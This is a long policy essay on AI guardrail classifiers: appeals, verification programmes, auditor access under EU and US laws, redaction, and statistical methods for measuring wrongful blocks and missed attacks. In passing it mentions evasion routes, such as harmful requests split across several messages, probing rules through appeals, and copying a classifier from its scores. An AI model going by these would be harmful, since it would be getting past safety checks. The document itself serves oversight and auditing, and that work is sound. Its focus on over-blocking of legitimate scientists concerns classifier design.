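Wrong decisions about accounts can be hard to undo. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited some of the accounts it suspected of dangerous biology work to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's September 2026 report left out the scientists' names because exposure could harm legitimate research, but the company shared its findings with government authorities, safety organisations and industry partners. If one of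 those scientists turned out to be innocent, Anthropic would need to restore the account and send a correction to everyone who had received the finding.

Feedback becomes an appeal when somebody with the power to reverse the decision reviews the case and tells the user the result. Large operators could probably afford this for blocked requests, though they may object that they can't. For example, a hypothetical service that handles 100 million exchanges a day would flag 50,000 of them at the 0.05% rate seen in the live trial of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. If users appealed 2% of those decisions and each review took ten minutes, the work would take about 167 hours a day, or roughly 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A guardrail with a wide safety margin would need more reviewers, but a company of that size could probably afford them too.

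Appeals also attract people who want to learn what the detection rules block. If every appeal ends in one of three short standard replies, each reveals at most 1.6 bits of information. These people also have to describe their purpose and wait for a human, so they can learn much faster by sending new requests to the classifier.

### Checking the person

Companies have put more effort into programmes that approve trusted users in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a pilot based on users' identity and other signs of trust. OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards it was still adjusting could affect security professionals, and that finding flaws in code can help someone either fix the code or attack it. Research teams that need more capable or more permissive models can ask to join an invite-only programme. Anthropic runs a similar Cyber Verification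 Program for its customers but doesn't yet offer Opus 5.5 through it.

Verification matters even more in biology, where the guardrail blocks much professional work by design. After its August update, Anthropic wrote that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research and drug development. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations more permissive safeguards for their internal research. In early September, Anthropic described it as an "invite-only beta", as quoted in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Anthropic has also set up an access programme with the US government for the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 that it reserves for vetted organisations. When the model launched, Anthropic expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

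These programmes check the person instead of explaining the rule. Like other signs of trust in an account, approval lowers the estimated chance that a request is harmful, so a verified virologist can get an answer to a question that the guardrail would block from a stranger. She can do her work without the operator revealing anything about its classifier. For people who need blocked material every day, this works better than having to win an appeal each time.

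Verifying a user doesn't establish whether a particular block was right. A verified user can still be blocked, because Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers for the same categories of harm, according to Anthropic documentation that IntuitionLabs quotes. A background check can also miss a malicious employee or a stolen password.

Many honest people can't use these programmes. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations, so a student or an independent researcher has nobody to apply on their behalf. An invite-only programme leaves out anyone the company hasn't noticed. Someone with a single question about a toxin won't spend weeks on an application. Belonging to an institution can also count against a scientist. In one case from Anthropic's September report, a user's link to a military research institute made a proposal to modify a virus look more worrying.

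Verification may also make things worse for unverified users. Suppose a guardrail receives 10,000 virology requests of one kind, and five are harmful. The chance of harm is 1 in 2,000, so an operator with a limit of 1 in 1,000 answers them. If verified laboratories then move 8,000 of the harmless requests to a separate system, five of the remaining 2,000 are harmful. The chance is now 1 in 400, so the operator has reason to block all of them, although the unverified users have changed nothing. The operator also hears fewer complaints from the experts best able to spot its mistakes.

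An operator can reduce this problem by approving projects as well as organisations. When Anthropic offered research grants for work on rare diseases, it told applicants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". A graduate student could apply with a project description and a letter from a supervisor. Reviewers would need to read each proposal, but they wouldn't have to trust everyone at the student's university with every question.

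### One blocked request, from notice to remedy

A virologist at a small public laboratory in the EU asks Fable 5.1 why a weakened measles strain used in vaccines grows unevenly in her cell cultures. Her question triggers the biology guardrail, and Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic's current procedure would give her a notice, a labelled answer and a feedback button. An operator could use the legal models above to build the fuller procedure described below without publishing its classifier.

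The notice states that her question triggered a biology check and that she hasn't broken a rule. It also names the model that answered and includes a case number and an appeal link. Opus 5's answer misses the problem, so she appeals. The form has questions about her goal, her workplace and the project's safety approvals. Everyone who appeals a biology block gets the same form, so the questions reveal nothing about her case.

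The operator's reviewer, who has training in biology, first reads the virologist's request and statement and decides whether the published policy permits the work. The reviewer opens the technical record, with the score, the classifier's version and the written rule that seems to apply, only after making that decision, because someone who saw a high score first might look for a danger to match it. If the operator has agreed not to keep the laboratory's data, the virologist has to send the text again so that the reviewer can rerun the classifier on it.

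If the reviewer finds that the request falls outside the classifier's scope, the guardrail made a mistake even by the operator's own definition. The operator then lets Fable 5.1 answer, refunds the charge for the refused request, removes the flag from the user's account and, if she agrees, adds the case to its tests for the next version.

More probably, the reviewer will find that the classifier worked as intended, because Anthropic treats virology as dual-use. If the procedure corrected only classifier errors, the reviewer would have to reject her appeal, even if sure that she was making a vaccine. The operator can instead grant her project a six-month exemption and remove the flag, so her normal work doesn't count against her later. If the reviewer thinks the request is too dangerous to answer even for her, the reply cites the part of the published policy that forbids it and includes instructions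 for getting an outside review.

An outside reviewer acts as a special advocate who can also decide the case. The reviewer hears from the virologist before seeing the secret record, then checks whether the operator's reply matches what its system did. The table shows how much each party knows.

| Party | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | The notice, her own request, both models' names, the reasoned reply | Explain her work, appeal, ask for an outside review |
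| Operator's reviewer | Her statement, the request, the score, the classifier's version and the rule applied | Correct the mistake, grant an exemption, uphold the block |
| Outside reviewer | Everything the operator's reviewer saw, plus the reply | Overturn the decision, or confirm it without revealing the rule |
| Data protection authority or court, if the law applies | Whatever it needs, including alleged trade secrets | Decide how much she may see and order a remedy |

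The virologist never learns the score or the rule behind it. If both reviewers uphold the block, she has to accept that two people with access to the record found the decision justified, and she has more reason to believe the reviewer the operator can't dismiss.

If she wins, the operator also has to change what its system does. Her question is still in the conversation, so it may trigger the same block unless the exemption applies to her account before she returns to Fable 5.1.

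## Giving auditors access that the public does not have

An outside reviewer who decides one virologist's appeal can't tell whether the same guardrail stops hundreds of others who never complained. To find out, someone has to examine many decisions together, along with the rules and thresholds behind them. An operator can't safely publish all of this, but can show it to a few people who agree to keep it private. Tiered disclosure means deciding how much information each group gets based on what it has to check and how much harm a leak would do.

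The EU, California and Illinois have passed laws that give auditors some form of access that the public does not have. Of these laws, only the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires auditors to look at how a company treats individual users, and it does not cover most private chatbots.

### Who may see what

How much access someone gets should depend on the claim they want to check. For example, Anthropic says its own tests show that its August update greatly reduced biology fallbacks. The public can only read that claim. A university researcher could check part of it by sending the same harmless biology questions to the old and new classifiers. An auditor could also read the change log, ask why Anthropic chose those tests, and check whether the update mostly removed fallbacks on harmless work.

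The table shows one way to divide the access. It follows the earlier judgements about which parts of the detection logic help evaders.

| Who | What they see | Under what secrecy | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Policy, clear examples, error rates, dates of changes | None | Anything |
| Vetted researchers | Harmless test sets, decisions with personal details removed, test access that shows only the outcome | A data agreement and a security check | Their findings, after the operator has had 30 days to point out dangerous details |
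| Auditors | Rule text, thresholds, the full change log, logged decisions, private test sets, live access with scores | Work on the operator's premises or a locked-down computer | A signed report, with redactions that the operator has to justify |
| Regulators and courts | The complete audit report and any evidence behind it | Official secrecy, and use only for checking compliance | Their decision and the reasons for it |

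An auditor with live access can send requests to the real classifier and read the scores while the weights stay on the operator's machines, so nobody listed in the table needs a copy of them. But scores make a classifier much easier to copy, so the operator should cap the number of requests and record each one.

Logged decisions need a different kind of protection because they contain users' private text. The auditor could read them on a computer with no internet connection and take away only counts and conclusions. If a customer has chosen zero data retention, the log may hold just a category and a time, which is too little for the auditor to judge whether the block was right. The audit report should state how many decisions the auditor couldn't check for this reason.

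An operator also has to decide whom to admit. A team auditing a biology guardrail needs people who understand classifiers and somebody who can recognise ordinary vaccine research. A scientist from a competing AI company might have the right skills, but she would also learn things her employer could use.

The auditor and the operator should agree on what the auditor may publish before the work begins, because afterwards the operator knows which results are bad and may try to suppress them. At a minimum, the auditor should be free to state whether the operator's public claims were accurate, how often the guardrail stopped harmless requests, and whether the operator refused access to anything. Reporting refusals prevents an operator from withholding the most important file and then advertising a clean audit.

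### Audits and researcher access under the DSA

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to its data and premises. The audit covers the DSA's whole chapter of duties. For platforms, these include statements of reasons and complaint handling, so the audit covers decisions about users.

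Private chatbots aren't online platforms, so this duty doesn't apply to them directly. The Commission could designate a chatbot's web search function as a search engine, but the audit would mainly cover broad risks to society, because the rules on statements of reasons and complaints don't apply to search engines as such. An operator could still copy the arrangement voluntarily.

Article 40 gives two further groups access. Regulators can demand data and have the company explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, but may use the data only to check compliance with the DSA. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the request to the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must study systemic risks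 in the EU or a company's measures against them. These risks include harm to freedom of expression and information, so a study of whether a guardrail keeps scientists from lawful information could plausibly qualify if Article 40 covered the service.

The company has 15 days to object that the access would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. For instance, if a researcher asked for a guardrail's thresholds, the company could offer to run her test questions and give her the outcomes, which would probably still tell her what she needed to know.

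Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, and the European Commission advises that the public version must be "as complete as possible". But the company may remove anything that might disclose confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal, so that both can check whether the removals were honest.

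### What the published audits reveal

In 2023 the European Commission predicted that publishing the audit reports would bring "a step-change in the transparency and accountability" of large platforms. Nineteen companies published the first reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reviewed most of them and found five structural problems that severely limited the reports' usefulness. Auditors left gaps in coverage without a legitimate reason, and seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in any depth, especially risks from the recommender systems that choose what users see.

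Removing every redaction wouldn't fix these problems, because a complete report can't contain an assessment that the auditor never made. The amount of blacked-out text is therefore a poor measure of how much a company is hiding. A redaction can also be trivial. *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the social network X's first report, still has "confidential" on its cover. Its opening pages leave out the name of the company's compliance contact, which protects an employee's privacy without hiding anything about the audit.

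The 86-page audit report that X (2025) published for August 2024 to June 2025 lists the auditor's test procedures, with the timing and result of each, and gives a separate conclusion for each part of an article. Readers can see how the auditor reached a conclusion, and a later auditor can repeat the test. DSA Observatory also found reports that disclosed the benchmarks companies had set for their own compliance. A guardrail audit could likewise publish the operator's definition of a false positive, which readers need in order to compare error rates between operators.

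Auditors can also compare records that a company keeps for different purposes. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines audits and the EU's public database of moderation decisions as ways to verify what platforms report about themselves. AI operators have no such database for guardrails, but some have billing records. An auditor could compare the number of refusals Anthropic billed for with the number it reported.

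### State laws in the US

The first US state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, deal with catastrophes. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require an audit. Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

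The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same wording and adds an audit requirement. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read files on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe the methods used, the kinds of information examined and any material departures from the law, and must name everyone who worked on it.

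The Illinois audit covers only a small part of what a guardrail does. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biology guardrail is one of the controls against such a risk, so the auditor could ask whether the developer ran it as promised. But a guardrail that stopped a third of all harmless virology questions would not violate the law for that reason. An operator could write a limit on wrongful blocks into its framework, which would give the auditor a reason to check it. The operator might later argue, though, that the promise had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

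The law also requires developers to publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" when they release a model, and the audit covers this duty. An auditor might therefore be able to check whether a developer had disclosed a hidden limit like the one Anthropic put on AI research with Fable 5. Anthropic would probably have passed, because it had described the limit in its system card, which the law accepts as a place to disclose it. The clause does not require developers to notify affected users.

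Illinois officials also receive less than EU regulators do. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and officials who ask for access get the redacted version again. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently thought officials might obtain one. Although the law's limit to "necessary" redactions sounds stricter than the EU's test of what publication "might" cause, the EU sends the full text to someone who can check the redactions. In Illinois, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows that a redaction was unjustified, and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality.

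California added two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria, and no company has to hire one of these organizations. The law refers to risks in general, so a company could ask for an assessment of its wrongful blocks. But the annual reports that the organizations must send to the state describe their methods, funding and governance, and don't have to include what they found at any company.

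AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and people can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official digest, which describes rules on auditors' independence and protection for whistleblowers at audit firms. The law doesn't require operators to let auditors examine their guardrails.

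| Law | Does it cover guardrail decisions about users? | Who sees the complete audit report? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Yes, on very large platforms, but rarely in private chatbots | The Commission and the national regulator |
| SB 53 | No, only controls on catastrophic risk | The law requires no audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only where they bear on catastrophic risk or published restrictions | The auditor and the developer |
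| SB 813 | Only if a company asks for it | The law doesn't specify |
| AB 1405 | It sets no subject for audits | The audited company |

More audit duties may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, calls the California laws "a big signal" and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would make large developers hire licensed auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. If the new duties use the Illinois definition of risk, a company could have several audits a year without anybody checking how often it turns away honest scientists.

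### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Some companies already let outsiders test their guardrails, though no law requires them to. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's original safeguards and the version Anthropic retrained after the Amazon report.

Anthropic's announcement gives a single favourable verdict on both versions of the classifier and no figures from CAISI's tests. Readers can't tell how much the new version improved on the old one, or whether the improvement justified flagging more harmless coding requests. A short public summary could have stated how many attacks the testers tried, how long they had and how much they knew about the design, without helping anyone repeat an attack.

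Anthropic has since promised wider access. Before releasing a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will let selected government partners work with its technical staff to test the model and its safeguards. When somebody finds a serious jailbreak, it will also share the safeguard it builds in response, so that the government can test it independently. These commitments mainly concern misuse, but with little extra effort the testers could use the same access to send a thousand harmless questions from public-health laboratories and count how many the guardrail stops.

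Operators can also admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for months and see decisions as staff make them. An annual auditor might learn from the change log that a threshold moved in June, but an evaluator in the meeting where staff discussed the change could ask how many more harmless requests it would block and whether anyone had measured that. Evaluators may start to think like colleagues, or avoid awkward questions so that they keep getting invited. An outside organization could reduce these risks by paying the evaluators, replacing them every year, and announcing publicly if the company cuts off their access.

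### Objections to privileged access

Auditors depend on the companies that pay them, so the laws try to protect their independence through rules about money. Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, excludes auditors with conflicts of interest, including firms that recently sold the company other services related to the matters under audit. The DSA, Illinois and SB 813 all forbid fees that depend on the audit's result.

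Auditors still want to be hired again under these rules. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and could keep the client for ten years, the longest period the DSA allows. A harsh first report wouldn't affect that year's fee, but it would put the other $9 million at risk. A regulator could remove most of this pressure by choosing the auditor from a register and appointing it for a fixed term that the company pays for but can't end early. California's register could provide the candidates, although AB 1405 doesn't give the state power to assign auditors to companies.

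The prospect of a job with the audited company creates a similar conflict. An earlier version of AB 1405, described in a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The digest of the signed law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply as soon as their work on the audit ends.

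Auditors can leak, and each additional person with access adds some risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, a group of 20 has about an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a group of five has about a 5% chance. An operator can reasonably keep the group small and divide the material, so that the person who checks wrongful blocks never sees the attacks that get past the guardrail.

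Security rules can also weaken the audit. An auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will struggle to defend a finding that the operator disputes six months later. The auditor could instead take notes and leave them on the operator's premises in a sealed file, which the operator can't open or delete but a regulator could open in a dispute. Later sections describe cryptographic methods that can replace some of this access, but a cryptographic proof can't establish whether a question about measles was harmless.

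Confidentiality agreements need exceptions too. The earlier version of AB 1405 let an auditor disclose a company's confidential information in response to a court order or a regulator's official inquiry. An exception like this lets an auditor who finds a serious violation answer truthfully when an official asks. An operator could go further and let the auditor report the violation to the regulator without being asked.

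**Regulators may want to control the guardrail.** A government that can read a guardrail's rules may ask for new ones, and a system built to block questions about pathogens could also be made to block questions about a protest. Officials could use the logs to identify people who asked about a sensitive subject. Governments can influence guardrails even without a formal right to inspect them. Anthropic, for example, was "working closely with the government" when it retrained Fable 5's classifier under export controls. The change had a plausible safety purpose, but users had no part in the decision.

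Regulators should be able to inspect the guardrail but not change it. Keeping them out entirely would leave the operator to judge itself, and wouldn't stop officials from making requests in private. The operator could record every government request in the change log, with the date, the legal basis, what the operator did and the expected effect on harmless user requests. The auditor would then publish how many government requests there were and how many the operator accepted. Regulators should see users' text only when they need it to decide a particular complaint, with names removed where possible.

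**Companies can use redaction to hide embarrassing results.** "Trade secret" and "confidential information" are broad terms, so an operator could claim that its false-positive rate is commercially sensitive because customers who saw it might go to a competitor. Employees may be the only people who know that the real motive is embarrassment. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a violation to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But it covers catastrophic risk, so it may not protect an employee who objects to the company hiding how often its guardrail blocks harmless questions.

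### When a redaction is justified

A redaction is justified if the operator can name a specific harm that the passage would help somebody cause, and if no smaller cut would prevent it. Take this paragraph from an invented audit report:

> Version 14 of the biology classifier blocks requests that score 0.62 or more. It blocked 310 of 1,000 harmless virology questions and missed most harmful requests that users split across three messages. Staff reported the false positives to managers in May, and the company released this version in June.

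The operator can remove the threshold's value, because someone with a good copy of the classifier could use it, but it doesn't need to remove the whole sentence, since readers can safely know that a threshold exists. The weakness with split requests would help an attacker immediately, so the operator can withhold it until a new version fixes the problem. The sentences about the error rate and the date of a warning should stay, however bad they look, because neither helps anyone get a forbidden answer.

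A reviewer can detect a redaction made out of embarrassment by asking whether the operator would have published a better result. If the guardrail had stopped only 3 of the 1,000 harmless questions instead of 310, the operator would presumably have published the figure, and 310 gives an evader no more practical help than 3 does. This test is less reliable for missed attacks. An operator might publish that its guardrail misses 1 attack in 1,000 but withhold that it misses 600, and the higher figure would encourage attackers to try. In that case, the reviewer should ask the operator to publish the figure later or less precisely, instead of assuming that the operator is dishonest.

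The public version could read:

> Version 14 of the biology classifier blocks requests above a set score. [The number is withheld because it would help people adjust their requests. This redaction will be reviewed in 12 months.] The classifier blocked 310 of 1,000 harmless virology questions. [One weakness is withheld because it would help attackers. It will be published when it is fixed, or reviewed in 90 days.] Staff reported the false positives to managers in May, and the company released this version in June.

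Someone outside the company has to read both the full and redacted reports and be able to restore a passage. Under the DSA, a regulator could do this, since it receives the full report and the reasons for each cut. In Illinois, the operator would have to give the auditor that power by contract. Without review dates, an operator that never fixes a weakness could withhold it forever. If the weakness is still there after 90 days, the reviewer can extend the redaction and publish that the company has missed its deadline.

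## Measuring wrongful interventions from logs and samples

An auditor who can see a guardrail's decisions can work out how often it stops harmless work and publish the counts and percentages without revealing detection logic or helping evaders word their requests. But the same guardrail can look nearly perfect or mostly wrong depending on which percentage the auditor reports.

### Two error rates for one guardrail

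Suppose a guardrail receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The guardrail stopped 5,945 requests, of which 4,995 (84%) were harmless. It received 999,000 harmless requests in total, so its false-positive rate was 0.5%. The operator can truthfully report the 0.5%, and a critic can truthfully report the 84%. The false-positive rate is the chance that a harmless request is stopped. The 84% matters more for the wording of a notice, since a notice that implied wrongdoing would be false about five times in six.

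The 84% also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same guardrail would stop 9,500 of them, along with 4,950 harmless ones. Only 34% of the stopped requests would then be harmless, even though the classifier hadn't improved. An auditor comparing two companies should therefore report both the percentage of harmless requests that are stopped and the percentage of stopped requests that are harmless, because the company with the higher base rate will look more accurate on the second.

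### Checking the requests that the guardrail stopped

In practice, nobody knows at the start how many flagged requests are harmless. The auditor can draw 400 of them at random and ask reviewers to judge each one. If 336 prove harmless, the estimate is 84%, with a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 400) ≈ 0.036

The auditor can then report 84%, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, at the 95% confidence level. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the amount of traffic, so 400 cases would give almost the same margin for a guardrail that had flagged five million requests. To halve the margin, the reviewers would have to read 1,600 cases.

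This sample also gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail flags. If 84% of the 5,945 flagged requests are harmless, the guardrail wrongly flagged about 4,994. Nearly all of the million requests are harmless, so the rate is about 4,994 divided by a million, or 0.5%. A few hundred undiscovered attacks would barely change it.

The auditor has to draw the cases at random rather than rely on appeals. People who appeal are probably more confident than average that they did nothing wrong, and many others who were wrongly stopped will have given up or used another model.

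### Finding the requests that got through

A random sample works badly for false negatives because they are so rare. The example has 50 harmful requests among the 994,055 that the guardrail passed. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of the passed requests would find an average of 0.5 harmful ones, and about 60% of the time they would find none.

A guardrail may have missed many harmful requests even if reviewers find none in a random sample of the requests it passed. If they find none among n requests, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate p. Finding none in 3,000 therefore limits the rate to about 0.1%. But 0.1% of the passed requests is 994, so a guardrail that caught 950 harmful requests could still have missed more than half. To show with the same confidence that it had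 missed no more than 50, the reviewers would need to read about 60,000 requests without finding a harmful one.

The auditor can search more efficiently by sampling in score bands. Suppose 4,000 of the passed requests scored just below the threshold, and 30 of the 50 misses are among them. Reviewers who read half of that band would expect to find 15, which gives an estimate of 30 for the band, plus or minus about 11. They can read a smaller share of the lower bands and weight each result by the size of its band, so the extra reading near the threshold doesn't distort the total.

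Score bands mainly help find attacks the classifier almost caught, because a well-disguised attack gets a low score. If the other 20 misses are spread over the remaining 990,000 requests, reviewers who read another 8,000 requests would probably find none of those misses.

For disguised attacks, the auditor has to supply the harmful requests. It could write 300 that the policy clearly forbids, send them from ordinary accounts and count how many the guardrail stops. If the guardrail stops 285, the catch rate is 95%, plus or minus 2.5 points. These test requests cover only the attacks the auditor thought of, so real attackers may do better. The operator must not recognise the requests, or it could treat them differently from real traffic. The requests could get the accounts closed or reported, so the auditor should first leave a sealed list of the requests with someone both sides trust.

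Seeded cases can also measure wrongful blocks in fields that rarely appear in a random sample. An auditor who wants to know how often the guardrail wrongly blocks virologists can send 1,000 harmless virology questions instead of relying on the few that might appear among 400 flagged requests.

### What the log has to record

The operator's log needs at least six fields for each decision:

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
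|---|---|
| Rule version | Whether errors rose or fell after an update |
| Category | Which classifier makes the most mistakes |
| Score band | Where to look for misses, without exposing exact scores |
| Action | Whether the guardrail blocked the request, delayed it or switched models |
| Notice sent | Whether the operator hid any intervention from the user |
| Appeal result | How often the operator reversed its own decisions |

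The operator also has to count the requests it let through in each score band, because without those totals an auditor could calculate the 84% but not the 0.5%.

A count of refusals can overstate or understate the effect on users. One customer whose agent hands work to other agents might account for a dozen refusals. A conversation can also stay on the fallback model after a refusal, so a student whose first question triggers the guardrail may appear in the log as one refusal even though she received ten weaker answers. Anthropic's developer guide recommends recording refusals and fallback answers as separate events. An auditor should ask for both counts and the number of different users affected.

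### Agreeing on what was harmless

The count of 336 harmless cases depends on how the reviewers define harmless. For cybersecurity, they could use a scheme that Anthropic published after redeploying Fable 5. It has four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing exploits, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work such as debugging. Anthropic intends its classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests. It also blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk dual-use requests as part of the safety margin.

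Suppose the 336 cases consist of 136 benign requests and 200 low-risk ones. An operator that counts only the benign requests as mistakes will report that 34% of its interventions were wrongful, while a critic who counts both groups will report 84%. Both figures come from the same labels for the same 400 cases, so the audit report should give the number in each group.

A request may be correctly labelled high-risk even though the person who sent it has done nothing wrong. Anthropic says a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and whether they have permission, and reviewers can rarely establish either from the text of a request. For each case, reviewers could judge whether the operator's rules called for the block and whether anything in the request suggested harm. They should be free to answer "can't tell" to either question.

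Two reviewers should label each case separately, without seeing the score, and a third can settle disagreements. The auditor should also report how often the first two agreed, allowing for luck. Two people who each call 84% of cases harmless would agree on 73% of them even if they labelled at random. If they agree on 90%, then:

agreement beyond chance = (0.90 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.63

Statisticians call this number kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A low value may mean that the policy is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, in which case users can't be expected to follow it either.

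Small labelling errors matter most when searching for misses, the harmful requests that a guardrail let through. If reviewers mislabel one in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, a sample of 10,000 passed requests will produce about ten false alarms and an average of 0.5 real misses. A second reviewer should therefore recheck every request that the first labels harmful.

### Comparing languages and groups of users

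A guardrail that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests overall can have a much higher error rate for some users. Suppose 900,000 of the harmless requests are in English and the guardrail wrongly flags 3,600 of them, or 0.4%. The other 99,000 are in Portuguese, and it wrongly flags 1,395, or 1.4%. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but a harmless request in Portuguese is 3.5 times as likely to be flagged as one in English.

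The guardrail may stop Portuguese speakers more often because more of them are nurses who ask about infections, rather than because the classifier treats the language differently. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can have a professional translate 1,000 harmless questions and then send both versions. Suppose 18 questions get different results, and in 15 of those cases the guardrail stops only the Portuguese version. If both languages were equally likely to trigger the guardrail, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

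An auditor who compares 40 languages this way should expect about two to look unusual by chance at the 95% level, and should retest those with new questions. The same method works for groups such as students, hospitals and small companies. Operators usually don't know their users' ethnicity or religion, and shouldn't start collecting such data for an audit. The auditor can instead write harmless requests that differ only in a name or a place.

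### Requests that nobody may read

Reviewers can't label a request that the operator has deleted. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. An auditor who visits once a year would find only the last month's text, and so needs to draw and label a sample every month.

Some customers' requests aren't available even for that long. Since September 2026, Anthropic has let eligible enterprise customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention while it builds a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Under that system, the customer will do any human review by default, and an auditor would presumably need each customer's permission to read anything. The sample an auditor could read might then leave out many hospitals and drug companies, whose work a biology guardrail is especially likely to stop.

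The auditor can calculate how much the unreadable requests could change the result. If 30% of the flagged requests are unreadable and 84% of the others are harmless, the share of all flagged requests that are harmless could be from 59% to 89%. That range is much wider than the sampling error of a few points, and reading more of the available requests won't narrow it.

In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a second AI model could judge a guardrail's decisions so that no person has to read the requests. They ran 13 public datasets of labelled texts through a guardrail and recorded whether each decision was right. They then trained the second model on 12 of the datasets to predict whether a decision was correct and tested it on the thirteenth, because real traffic also differs from the data a model has learned from. They repeated this until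 each dataset had served as the test.

In the most successful version, GPT-5.4 read the text, the guardrail's decision and ten worked examples. For customers who don't allow even a machine to read their text, the researchers tried using a fingerprint of the text instead. To make one, they removed personal details, converted the text into 3,072 numbers, kept only whether each number was positive or negative, and added random noise. A small neural network then judged the decision from the fingerprint.

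The table shows how often each method judged the guardrail's decisions correctly, averaged over the 13 datasets. The first column of results is the guardrail's own accuracy, which is also the score a method would get by assuming the guardrail is always right.

| Guardrail | Assume it is always right | Best version of GPT-5.4 | Fingerprint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 59% |
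| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 72% |

A model that reads the text can therefore find many of a weak guardrail's mistakes, while fingerprints add little. These guardrails made far more mistakes than the one in the worked example, partly because most of the datasets contained attacks. In that example, assuming the guardrail is always right would be correct for 99.5% of requests, whereas a second model that was wrong 16% of the time would make 160,000 mistakes while looking for the guardrail's 5,045.

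Faulkner and colleagues warn against using the method to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. On unfamiliar data, even the best-calibrated model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The models were better at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be correct. With GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the fifth of decisions with the highest confidence scores from one model were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth with the lowest.

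An auditor could use such a ranking in place of score bands. A hospital that keeps its own logs could review the least trusted decisions first, along with a few random ones, and send the auditor only the totals. It is uncertain how well this would find wrongful blocks, because only one of the 13 datasets, OpenOrca, consisted entirely of harmless requests, and on it GPT-5.4 did no better than trusting the guardrail. The guardrails tested were also openly available stand-ins for commercial ones.

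### Reading the published rates

Anthropic has published several intervention rates, all based on its own estimates or measurements. None is a false-positive rate in the sense used in the worked example.

| Figure | Denominator | Basis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.03%, for the hidden limit on AI research | All traffic, in an unstated unit | Estimate in the original system card | A later count, and the share that was harmless |
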